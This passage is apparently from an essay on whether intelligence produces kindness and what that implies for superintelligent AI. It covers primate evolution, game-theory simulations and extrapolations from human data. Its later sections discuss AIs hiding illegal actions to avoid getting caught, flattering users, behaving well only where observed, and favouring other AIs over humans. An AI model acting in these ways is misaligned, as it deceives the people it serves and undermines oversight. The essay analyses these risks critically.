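Some animals outside the primates evolved intelligence with very little social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Many of these animals live mostly alone, give their young little or no care and die after breeding once. Researchers have recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the species. Brains were larger in species that live in shallow water or near the sea floor, where food is richer and more varied. Sociable species did not have larger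 brains than solitary ones. Basava and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the large brains. But octopuses can solve problems and use tools, so at least a fair amount of intelligence can evolve without the social life that might have made primates care about each other.

### Deceiving rivals, sharing care and keeping the peace

Even if group life made human ancestors clever, its effect on their kindness depends on what the group rewarded. The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten emphasised the rewards of outwitting others. They collected reports of deception among wild primates. In one report, a young baboon screamed as if an adult had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food the adult had just dug up.

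In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) report that species with a relatively larger neocortex deceive more often. But they object that deception doesn't explain why primates live in close groups at all, since an animal that mainly gets robbed by its companions would be better off leaving.

A possible reply is that cooperation in groups has real benefits, which make deception worthwhile. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* describes a mathematical model in which animals help only those who seem to help in return, so a cheat gains by looking helpful. Deception can last alongside cooperation as long as it works less well when it becomes common, as it might if victims grew more suspicious. The model predicts that species which cooperate in more ways will also deceive more. On this account, evolution would have made human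 ancestors better at *cognitive empathy*, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. It would not necessarily have given them *empathic concern*, the tendency to be moved by another's welfare. The young baboon, for example, needed to know how his mother would react to a scream, which didn't require feeling sorry for the adult.

Judith Burkart and colleagues think that shared care of the young selected for a readiness to notice and meet the needs of others. Among marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys from Central and South America, fathers and older siblings carry infants and share food with them. Human mothers also rely on help from relatives and friends, unlike the mothers of other great apes. In 2014, Burkart and colleagues published a comparison of 15 primate species, including humans, that tested whether individuals would give food to others when they got none themselves.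 The species that shared the care of their young most were also the most willing to provide food.

This is a plausible origin for real concern, but it doesn't tie concern to intelligence. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the steepest downward shift in brain size in the primate tree came near the origin of the marmoset family, though they warn that the estimate rests on few species. These monkeys are among the most helpful primates, and they seem to have become so while their brains were getting smaller relative to their bodies. Burkart and colleagues suggest that humans are unusual because shared care arose in an ape that was already clever. If so, human intelligence and human concern had partly separate origins and came together somewhat by accident.

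Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham emphasise selection against aggression. Since 1959, researchers in Siberia have bred silver foxes for low fear and aggression towards people. Hare and colleagues found that pups from this line followed human pointing about as well as dog puppies do, and better than ordinary fox pups, although nobody had bred them for intelligence. Hare suggests that human ancestors similarly became calmer around each other, and could then use the intelligence they already had to cooperate.

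Wrangham distinguishes hot-tempered aggression from planned aggression. People are much slower than chimpanzees to attack each other in a rage, but they are very good at ambushes, executions and wars. He thinks early humans tamed themselves by ganging up to kill violent bullies. That would have removed hot tempers from the population while favoring people who could plan a killing with others. Planned aggression is the kind people fear from a superintelligent machine.

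The ability to cooperate may have evolved partly because of conflict between groups. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) modelled how this ability could evolve and found that it was more likely to arise first through such conflict and to help later with shared tasks such as getting food. If a machine acquired the same kind of cooperativeness, it might side with one group against others, so we would need to know which group.

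### A simulation of evolving brains

Nobody can observe the events that these accounts describe, but researchers can simulate the evolution of simple artificial brains to check whether cooperation would in principle select for intelligence. The clearest example is *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), in which artificial players repeatedly met in one of two games.

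| What happens in a round | Prisoner's dilemma: your points | Snowdrift game: your points |
|---|---|---|
| You defect, your partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| You cooperate, your partner defects | 1 | 2 |

The snowdrift game gets its name from two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would prefer the other to do the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. So, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player in a single round should cooperate if the partner is likely enough to defect. If a quarter of players cooperate, cooperating (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2) and defecting (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1) both earn 2.75 points on average. Some cooperation therefore survives even among players who never meet again.

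Each player was a small neural network, a set of linked units that turn inputs into an output. Its inputs were its own and its partner's points from the previous round, and its output was the probability that it would cooperate in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten processing units and ten memory units. McNally and colleagues used the number of these units as their measure of intelligence. A network with none of them could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

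Every generation contained 50 networks, and each played all the others. A network's fitness was its average number of points per round minus a penalty for its intelligence, because brains use a lot of resources. Fitter networks had more offspring, and mutations changed the offspring's connections and sometimes added or removed a unit. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

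Larger networks did evolve. Some copied their partner's last move, some kept cooperating after one defection but not two, and some cooperated at first and then defected. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level that a single round would support, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and about a quarter in the snowdrift game. This makes sense because a large brain uses resources without bringing any benefit in a population where everybody defects. It becomes useful when there are some cooperators to find and some defectors to avoid. As more networks became intelligent, even greater intelligence could also become an advantage, in the sort of arms race that Humphrey had imagined.

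But the more intelligent populations were not more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between a population's intelligence and how often its members cooperated was −0.23. In the snowdrift game it was 0.009, which is practically zero and is statistically significant mainly because the ten runs covered half a million generations in total.

Intelligence did make very high and very low levels of cooperation more common. Clever networks could cooperate selectively with others who cooperated, so cooperation sometimes rose very high. Once nearly everyone was cooperating, a simple network that always cooperated did just as well without the burden of a larger brain. These simple networks spread, but they were easy to exploit, so cheats spread after them. Cooperation then collapsed, and the cycle could begin again.

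The simulation therefore supports the claim that cooperation can make intelligence advantageous, but not that intelligence makes a population nicer. It also leaves out much of what might have made human ancestors kind. The networks could not favour relatives, raise young or choose partners, and each population played only one game. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship might even hold intelligence back, because relatives can do well by helping each other unconditionally, which takes very little intelligence. They mention an earlier suggestion that the most cooperative species tend to be either very simple, such as microbes and ants, or very intelligent.

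The networks also had nothing resembling sympathy, because selection acted only on points. McNally and colleagues measured capacity for complicated behaviour rather than good judgement, much as biologists do when they compare species by brain size.

Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, modelled agents who could either act on instinct or stop and think. Selection favoured either agents who defected by instinct and never stopped to think, or agents who cooperated by instinct and used thought to notice when defecting would benefit them more. If human ancestors were like the second type, their kindness came from instinct, and thinking made them more selective about it.

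### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Another way to check whether cleverness and tolerance rise together is to compare real species. Chimpanzees and bonobos are particularly useful because their ancestors separated only about one or two million years ago and their brains are similar in size, though the bonobo's may be slightly smaller.

Groups of male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory and sometimes kill their neighbours. When Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled decades of field records in 2014, they counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and a single suspected killing by a bonobo. Researchers have watched far more chimpanzees than bonobos, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in killings. Neighbouring groups of bonobos often feed and groom together, and in experiments some bonobos have shared food with strangers.

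Bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees, but they don't seem to be smarter, which they would be if tolerance came with general intelligence. In a large set of tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2010, bonobos did better at tasks that involved understanding what others were doing or attending to, while chimpanzees did better at using tools and working out physical causes.

Tolerance seems to affect what bonobos and chimpanzees can do with their intelligence. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues, two apes had to pull together to bring a plank with food on it within reach. Both species did about equally well when the food lay in separate piles, but bonobos cooperated more when it lay in one pile that a single ape could grab. The chimpanzees understood the task but were worse at sharing the reward.

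In 2024 Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported that male bonobos behaved aggressively towards other males more often than male chimpanzees did, though bonobos almost never kill. The two species still show that close relatives can differ greatly in how they treat outsiders while differing little in overall intelligence, but one pair of species can't establish a general rule.

### Whether cleverer people are more empathetic

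Even if intelligence and concern for others increased together in human ancestors, they need not be correlated among people today. The forest trees' leaf traits, for example, were correlated between species but not within them.

Some supporters of the social brain hypothesis do compare members of the same species. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* compares wild fish of the same species and finds larger brains in the more social ones. According to *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, people with more friends and acquaintances tend to have larger brain areas for managing relationships, and studies of monkeys have found something similar. But a person can know many people and still treat them badly, as successful swindlers do. An active social life might also enlarge those brain areas, rather than result from them.

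The evidence on empathy depends greatly on which kind researchers measure. A common test of cognitive empathy shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what each person is feeling. In 2014 Crystal Baker and colleagues combined studies of this test and found a correlation of about 0.24 with intelligence. Some of that correlation may reflect vocabulary, because the choices include words like "aghast" and "incredulous". Even so, intelligence very likely helps people work out what others are thinking.

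*Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothesis that a species' ability to read minds depends mostly on its general cognitive capacity rather than on the complexity of its social life. If that is right, a machine could acquire excellent cognitive empathy just by becoming more intelligent, without any history of living in groups, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the machine to care about the mental states it recognizes.

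Empathic concern is harder to study, because no test has correct answers for how much someone cares. Researchers mostly ask people questions such as whether they feel sorry for those less fortunate. The more intelligent Chinese students in Guo's study reported more concern, but only in questionnaires like these. People aren't even good at rating their own cognitive empathy. In 2019, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld reviewed studies that had used both questionnaires and tests, and found that people's ratings of how well they understood others explained only about 1% of the variation in their test scores.

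So the link with intelligence is clearest for the ability to understand what others think and feel, which a swindler also needs. Some people with many psychopathic traits read others well but care little about their feelings, which shows that this kind of empathy can exist without concern for others.

### Why a statistical link through empathy proves little

In studies like Guo's, researchers use *mediation analysis* to attribute part of the link between intelligence and helping to empathy. They estimate how much empathy rises with intelligence, and how much helping rises with empathy among people of equal intelligence. They then multiply the two estimates and treat the product as the part of the link that runs through empathy.

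The calculation gives a sensible answer only if empathy causes helping and nothing else connects them. Suppose instead that empathy has no effect on helping, but that intelligence raises both a little and correlates 0.2 with each. The students are describing themselves, so a wish to look good also raises both scores and adds 0.36 to the correlation between empathy and helping, which is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.40.

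A researcher who didn't know about the wish to look good would estimate the effect of empathy on helping, at equal levels of intelligence, as

(0.40 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2²) = 0.375

Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.075, more than a third of the total link of 0.2 between intelligence and helping. A researcher using this analysis would wrongly attribute that share to empathy, which played no part in the link. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

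When students answer all the questions on the same day, it is also hard to tell what came first. Volunteering at a hospice may make someone more empathetic. Or intelligence may lead people into jobs and friendships in which helping is normal, and they may then describe themselves as empathetic because they help.

Experiments provide better evidence for one of the two steps. From the late 1970s onwards, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked some people to imagine how a person in trouble felt and others to stay objective. Those who imagined the person's feelings usually felt more concern and offered more help. This is good evidence that concern leads people to help. It doesn't show that greater intelligence leads to greater concern, which is the step optimists about machines need most. Batson's participants also had ordinary human motives, so imagining someone's distress could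 move them to help.

### What training would have to reward

If concern for others evolved because it helped people survive or reproduce in particular circumstances, an artificial agent should acquire it only if its training applies pressures similar to those that selected for it in humans. The training required would depend on which account of human evolution is right.

| What paid for human ancestors | Something similar in training | What a machine might acquire |
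|---|---|---|
| Outwitting rivals | Rewarding it for beating or fooling others | Skill at predicting and deceiving people |
| Helping to raise the young | Rewarding it for meeting the needs of those who cannot repay it | Helpfulness, and perhaps concern |
| Keeping one's temper among people who punish bullies | Discarding versions that behave aggressively | Restraint where others can see it |

Even the right reward might not be enough to give a machine empathy. Natural selection worked on animals that already had feelings and bonds between mothers and infants, whereas rewarding a machine may, as Byrnes warns, only teach it to act empathetic.

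The prediction might also fail for a machine that learns by imitating human text. It might pick up some of people's concern for others without going through anything like their evolution, just as it learns English without having been a child. That concern would still result from selection, but selection on the people who wrote the text.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to select for traits much worse than concern. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that evolution needs only variation, some way for successful traits to persist, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Selection could also be fast, since millions of generations of AIs might pass in one human lifetime.

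Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has every option the first one has, plus any illegal ones it can hide. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it or lose business to it. Selfish AIs can therefore spread even if nobody wants them. As companies hand more decisions to AIs to keep up, people also lose much of their ability to choose differently.

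Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that made humans cooperative would also restrain AIs. Like Fox, he expects the trading of favours to stop once people have little to offer. Kin selection makes animals help their relatives, because relatives share their genes. The usual rule is that helping evolves if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, so kinship would lead AIs to favour each other. Competition between groups has the same drawback, because chimpanzees that are loyal to their own group can be vicious to other groups. If AIs acquired human-like loyalty through such competition, they would probably feel it towards other AIs.

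He is more hopeful about what he calls reverse dominance, in which the weaker members of a group band together to stop the strong from exploiting them. This resembles Wrangham's story about bullies. Applied to AI, it would require people, or AIs on their side, to notice dangerous systems and remove them while they still could.

Francis Heylighen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from evolution in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026. He agrees that natural selection promotes selfishness. Organisms must find food and avoid danger to survive, and they compete for food, so evolution gave animals drives to acquire resources and dominate rivals. But an AI does not have to keep itself alive, because engineers supply its electricity, and the traits that spread among AIs are the ones users find useful. Heylighen therefore expects AIs to be submissive, and he worries more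 that they will flatter people than that they will try to conquer them.

Heylighen bases his claim that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden on how minds cope with too many possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than anyone could ever examine, and real life is far more complicated. Animals manage because their senses and feelings direct them to what matters. Pain, for example, leads them to avoid a thorn bush. Heylighen argues that a mind with one final goal but no values of this kind would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities. Language models avoid this by learning from human text what people find relevant, and he thinks they absorb human ethics along with it. If asked to design a paperclip factory, such a model would not suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its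 training would make that a plausible next step.

The point about relevance is a good one, but an agent can judge what is relevant without having a sense of what is right. Octopuses presumably have values in Heylighen's sense, but those values don't stop some of them from eating each other. A chess program avoids examining every game by judging which positions are promising, and all its judgements serve winning. An AI that made paperclips could likewise learn to pay attention to wire prices, broken machines and safety inspectors, and ignore everything else.

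His argument is stronger for systems that imitate people, but he still assumes that most human writing expresses decent values. He also thinks it rarely includes plans for murder or theft, though crime novels are full of them. A system that has learned from these novels can continue a villain's speech as well as a saint's, so its conduct will depend on which character it is playing and on what its developers reward afterwards.

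Heylighen and Hendrycks disagree most about who will do the selecting. Heylighen imagines users who keep the systems that serve them well, while Hendrycks imagines companies and armies that keep the systems that beat their rivals. Both kinds of selection can reward usefulness, but an AI can be useful to its owner and harmful to everyone else, for example by hiding the owner's frauds. Heylighen accepts that some users will have bad intentions, and wants developers to train AIs to refuse them. This practice would have to survive competition from developers who don't follow it. Even well-meaning users who choose freely would select for AIs that please them, and more intelligence would make those AIs better at pleasing people, including by telling them what they want to hear.

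## Judging how far a pattern from the human range can be extended

Whatever causes the link between intelligence and good conduct, researchers have measured it only in humans, about 95% of whom have IQs between 70 and 130. Expecting a superintelligence to behave well because of this link means extrapolating well beyond the data. The risk depends on how far the machine's intelligence exceeds the human range and on whether the link applies to machines at all.

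### More ability and a different kind of mind

Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the British comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but Bostrom argues that this is only because we are used to the differences between humans and judge by those. Among all the minds that could exist, Arendt's and Hill's are very similar. If their brains lay side by side, you might be unable to tell which was whose, and under a microscope they would look even more alike.

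In a footnote, Bostrom grants that seemingly small differences can profoundly affect how a brain works. A psychopath's brain would also look much like Arendt's. But Arendt and Hill presumably both got hungry, grew fond of people and cared what others thought of them, and a machine need not do any of these things.

The comparison is about what kind of mind someone has, not how able it is. Suppose engineers copied a person's brain in fine detail, ran the copy on a computer and then made it more intelligent. Bostrom thinks it might keep some of that person's motives, though the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt them. Such a machine would be far from us in ability but close in kind. The chess programs of the 1950s were the reverse, since they played about as well as a human beginner but had none of a beginner's motives, such as wanting to impress a friend.

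The human pattern is a much better guide to the enhanced copy than to a program built only to count grains of sand. The copy starts out on the human curve, though we would still have to ask whether the effect of intelligence continues at higher levels. The program might never have been on that curve, even if it were no smarter than the average person.

Current AI systems are hard to place in the human range because, although they learn from human writing, their abilities don't fit together the way a person's do. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on long programming contests where solutions can always be improved. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but it reached a good standard (a performance of at least 1,600) on only 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for humans with similar ratings. By that measure it looked more like people rated several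 hundred points lower. A few very strong results had presumably raised its rating.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had a similar problem in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, when it tried to rate people and AI models on a single scale of ability. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost always answer a common-sense question about time or space, but AI models often get the first right and the second wrong. When the lab used all 38 of its benchmarks, average people ranked above experts, partly because researchers had mostly given average people the common-sense questions, which AI models find hard. The lab got a sensible order only after it dropped eight benchmarks.

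We can infer a lot about a person from a high test score because people are so similar in other ways, but we can't assume the same is true of a machine. A stronger claim, in an article from the University of Sydney (2026), is that tests of human ability measure something real in people, but in an AI measure only how well it does on the test. That goes too far, because the new results on open mathematical problems that OpenAI published in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, were not answers to test questions.

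### How wide the human range is

Some writers think humans differ very little in ability as well as in kind. Yudkowsky has defended a diagram that places a village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other on the scale of possible intelligence. If that is right, the human evidence covers a very small part of the scale, and a machine could pass through the human range almost at once. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he found this sort of argument really convincing when he first heard it, but that Katja Grace's research points the other way.

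*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, uses the gap between people who do the same job as one kind of evidence. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. These people were well above average, so the gap across the whole population should be wider.

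But differences in output can be larger than the differences in ability behind them. If a researcher's output depends on four skills multiplied together, someone who is 1.8 times as good at each will produce about 10.5 times as much (1.8⁴). AI Impacts also allows that learning, or skills that have little to do with intelligence, could explain some of these gaps.

The time machines took to cross the human range is better evidence. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which predict how two players will do against each other. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers were at beginner level by 1957 and passed the best humans in 2006, about 49 years later. AI Impacts (2020) also found that computers took over 30 years to go from beginner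 to superhuman at Go, and about 20 to go from beginner to a high professional level at the video game StarCraft. In image classification, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three years.

By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3,558. If the human and computer ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his best could expect to score only about two points in a hundred games against it. Even so, the program was 676 points above him, while he was more than 2,000 points above a beginner, so in chess, at least, humans span a large part of the range from beginner to best program.

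Language models have improved faster. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, they passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. Progress has been uneven, though. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by summer 2026 models had overtaken every group of humans on scientific knowledge, but were only reaching the level of skilled generalists at carrying out tasks as agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 35 times as long in three years.

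How long a machine takes to cross the human range depends on its developers' effort as well as the width of the range. A few programmers with slow computers might take decades to make the progress a rich company makes in a year. Language models might also spend longer in the human range than other machines would, because they learn from text that humans wrote.

AI Impacts gives a good reason not to conclude much from the differences between people. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would vary in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the human brain. Similarly, you can make a machine work worse by breaking a random part without learning how to make it work better.

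Overall, the human range of ability seems wide on many tasks. That helps the optimist a little, because the human evidence then covers a wider span of ability and a slightly superhuman machine lies only slightly outside it. But Arendt and Hill are still just as alike, and a chess program can go from beginner to champion without becoming the kind of mind the evidence is about.

### Extending the Swedish figures

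The Swedish data on giving and voting in effect stop about two standard deviations above the average IQ. The top band of the army's test included everyone with an IQ above 126, so a man with an IQ of 127 counts the same as one with an IQ of 160.

In Elinder and Erixson's draft, the chance of giving to charity rises by 7.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of intelligence, starting from about 17% for the average man. If that continued in a straight line, everyone would give once intelligence reached

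(100 − 17.3) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 11.6 standard deviations above the average

Voting starts from about 43% and rises by 12.8 points, so it would get there much sooner:

(100 − 42.7) ÷ 12.8 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations

The line for voting predicts that more than 100% of people with IQs above about 167 vote. That score is 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and perhaps one person in 300,000 has it, so the line fails even for some living people. The line for giving fails at low scores, where it predicts that nobody with an IQ below about 63 ever gives.

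The IQ scale isn't meaningful at 11.6 standard deviations, because an IQ score expresses how rare a performance is among people. We would expect only about one person in the world to be more than 6.3 standard deviations above the average. There is no agreed way to say how many standard deviations above the human average a machine is.

These slopes are also too steep for this purpose, because they include the part of the link due to shared causes. The slopes from twins are 4.7 points for giving and 4.8 for voting. With those slopes, the lines reach 100% at 17.6 and 11.9 standard deviations, which for voting means an IQ of about 280 instead of about 167.

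Even the most optimistic extrapolation supports only a modest conclusion. "Giving" here means making at least one gift of about $20 in four years, and a machine that was certain to do that could still do almost anything else.

### Three curves that fit the same people

A straight line is only one way to continue the pattern. Let *x* be the number of standard deviations above the average. Here are three formulas for the percentage of people who give:

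- Straight line: 17.3 + 7.1x
- Levelling curve: 17.3 + 40 × tanh(7.1x ÷ 40)
- Curve that turns down: 17.3 + 7.1x − 0.07x³

The function tanh starts out like a straight line and then flattens towards 1, so the second formula never gets above 57.3%.

| Standard deviations from the average | Straight line | Levelling curve | Curve that turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
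| 1 | 24.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 55.1% | 18.3% |

The formulas never differ by more than 0.6 points in the first four rows, which cover nearly everyone, so data on another million men would not help anyone choose between them. But at ten standard deviations, one formula predicts that nearly all agents give, another that about half do, and the third that giving has fallen back almost to the human average.

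The real figures don't follow any of these formulas exactly. Elinder and Erixson report that men in the top band were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom band, while all three formulas imply at least eight times, so the real curve is probably flatter at the bottom. Flattening all three curves there in the same way wouldn't help us tell what happens at the top.

A curve must eventually level off when the outcome is a percentage. Among the Finnish conscripts, offending stopped falling or even rose slightly near the top of the range. The best reason to expect a curve to turn down is probably the balance of power, since a much abler agent might no longer need people. Humans would all be on the rising part of such a curve, because no human has ever been able to do without everyone else.

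### Why a weak human link could still matter

The narrowness of the human data can also make the link look weaker than it is, an effect called *range restriction*. Lewis (2015) notes in *Why the tails come apart* that the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Height is a fairly poor guide to which professional players are best, because nearly all of them are tall. A statistician who studied only professionals might conclude that height hardly matters in basketball, even though it matters a lot among ordinary people.

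The Swedish survey of self-rated altruism shows how large the effect could be. One standard deviation of intelligence went with 0.15 standard deviations of altruism, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people. Now imagine a group of agents whose intelligence varies ten times as widely, while the slope and everything else that affects altruism stay the same. Intelligence would contribute a variance of (10 × 0.15)² = 2.25, and everything else about 0.98. The correlation would be

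1.5 ÷ √(2.25 + 0.98) ≈ 0.83

The link between intelligence and good behaviour in humans can't be dismissed just because it is small, since a weak influence can become the main one across a wide enough range of intelligence.

But the calculation assumes that intelligence is the only trait in which the agents vary more than people do. Different kinds of mind would also differ far more in their motives. If everything else that affects altruism also varied ten times as widely, the correlation would return to 0.15. Range restriction therefore supports the optimist's case most for enhanced copies of human brains, and least for machines whose designers could have given them almost any goal.

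### When two good things part at the extremes

Even if the link continues in a straight line, the most intelligent agent probably won't be the kindest. Lewis points out that a fast serve helps a tennis player win, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time.

He explains this with a simplified model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, they will probably be about average in conscientiousness, and with so few of them, it is unlikely that any will be two standard deviations above. There might be 500 people who are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 11 of them should be at least that conscientious. Those 11 have a combined score of at least 5, compared with about 4 for a typical member of the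 smaller group, so the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group.

*Large Deviations of Bivariate Gaussian Extrema* (van der Hofstad and Honnappa, 2019) shows mathematically how the strength of the correlation between two measures affects whether their highest values tend to belong to the same case or to different ones. In a related real-world example, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found that the link between intelligence and income does not hold among very high earners, according to PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*. They had noted beforehand that people with very high earnings greatly outnumber people with extremely high ability.

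If the link is weak, a mind could be far more exceptional in intelligence than in altruism. Suppose altruism rises by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence. A mind ten standard deviations above the average in intelligence would be far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, but on average it would be only 1.5 above in altruism, about as altruistic as the second-kindest child in a class of thirty. Because so much else affects altruism in people, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance that it was less altruistic than the average person.

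Two measures can diverge much more sharply than they do among Lewis's tennis players, who at least all serve well. Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that this happens with moral systems. Different systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Taken to extremes, one might recommend filling the universe with blissful nervous tissue, and another that everyone spend all their time singing hymns. Each would find the other's ideal abominable, not second best. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then end up far apart. Passengers who have only travelled on the shared track may not know which line they are on.

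Pleasing people and doing them good often call for the same actions. A doctor who wants grateful patients and a doctor who wants healthy ones will both set a broken leg. The two doctors start to act differently when a patient asks for opioids, and they would differ much more if they could make patients feel grateful whatever their condition. A machine's good conduct in ordinary cases might come from either aim, and its developers would find out which only when it could do things that no doctor can.

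This is a problem even for a machine that sincerely tries to be good. One commenter on Alexander's essay suggests that the machine should consider several moral views that agree about ordinary life and choose the option whose lowest rating from any of them is highest. That would rule out most extreme futures, since each is terrible on some view. This method requires the machine to care about our views in the first place.

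### Uncertainty rather than bad conduct

None of this is a reason to predict that very capable agents will behave badly. A curve that turns down and one that levels off fit the human data equally well. Inferring from the narrowness of the human range that a superintelligence will be cruel is also extrapolation, and it rests on less data than the optimistic prediction.

It is reasonable to predict a wide range of possible conduct, which gets wider as agents become more able and less like us. If we gave the three formulas equal weight, our best guess for giving at two standard deviations would be about 31%, and the formulas would almost agree. At ten, it would be about 54%, but the formulas' predictions would be up to 70 percentage points apart. For a mind of a different kind, all three formulas could be wrong. The passenger can likewise decline to board the giant rocket because the outcome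 is so uncertain, without believing that it will explode.

Gradual progress would make the uncertainty easier to deal with. If machines become more able a little at a time, as chess programs did, people can check whether each generation's conduct still fits the pattern before building the next. This works less well if progress is fast, or if conduct changes only once machines no longer need us.

Researchers could also find out if the prediction is wrong. If intelligence has the same effect in machines as the optimist thinks it has in people, equally capable machines should behave about equally well, whoever built them, and more capable ones should behave better. If the human pattern doesn't extend to machines, equally capable ones could behave very differently, depending on what their developers trained them to do.

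## Checking the predictions against AI systems

Each explanation of the human pattern implies something different about how AI systems should behave as they become more capable.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Intelligence improves the conduct of any mind | More capable systems behave better, however developers trained them |
| Good conduct pays | More capable systems cooperate more reliably, but only with partners who can reward or punish them |
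| A common cause improves both | Raising capability alone does not change conduct |
| Intelligence serves motives that nearly all humans share | Raising capability improves conduct only in systems that already have good aims |
| Intelligence and empathy evolved together | Systems become caring only if training rewards something like care |
| The pattern may hold only within the human range | Equally capable systems can behave very differently |

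### Stronger models usually get more training in good conduct

The obvious test is to compare weak models with strong ones. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) scored several generations of language models on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Both capability and trait scores rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Optimistically, this could be read as the same link between intelligence and good behavior that is seen in humans.

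But OpenAI also trained its models to behave well over that period. Developers do this by, for example, rewarding honest answers, and they usually give stronger models more of this training because stronger models can do more damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, interpret the rising scores as a sign that training has been moving models towards these traits. On that reading, the developer's effort is a common cause of ability and good conduct.

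Comparing models from the same developer helps rule out some common causes, as comparing brothers does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was built to reason.

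Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so if intelligence improves the conduct of any mind, something else must have outweighed that effect in OpenAI's models. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated or thought strategically, so differences in understanding don't seem to explain the gap in cooperation.

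Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%, which Affonso considers consistent with cooperation rising with capacity. But the models faced different opponents, which weakens the comparison. The larger models played only against simple fixed programs, many of which reward cooperation, while Haiku also played against other language models, including some that almost always defected. A model that cooperates only with cooperators would have cooperated less often against Haiku's opponents.

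### The same model with and without reasoning

A cleaner test would make one model more capable without changing anything else about it. The closest approximation is to let a model reason by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. This makes models much better at mathematics and planning.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players could keep 100 points or put them all into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so a contributor got back only 50 points from their own contribution.

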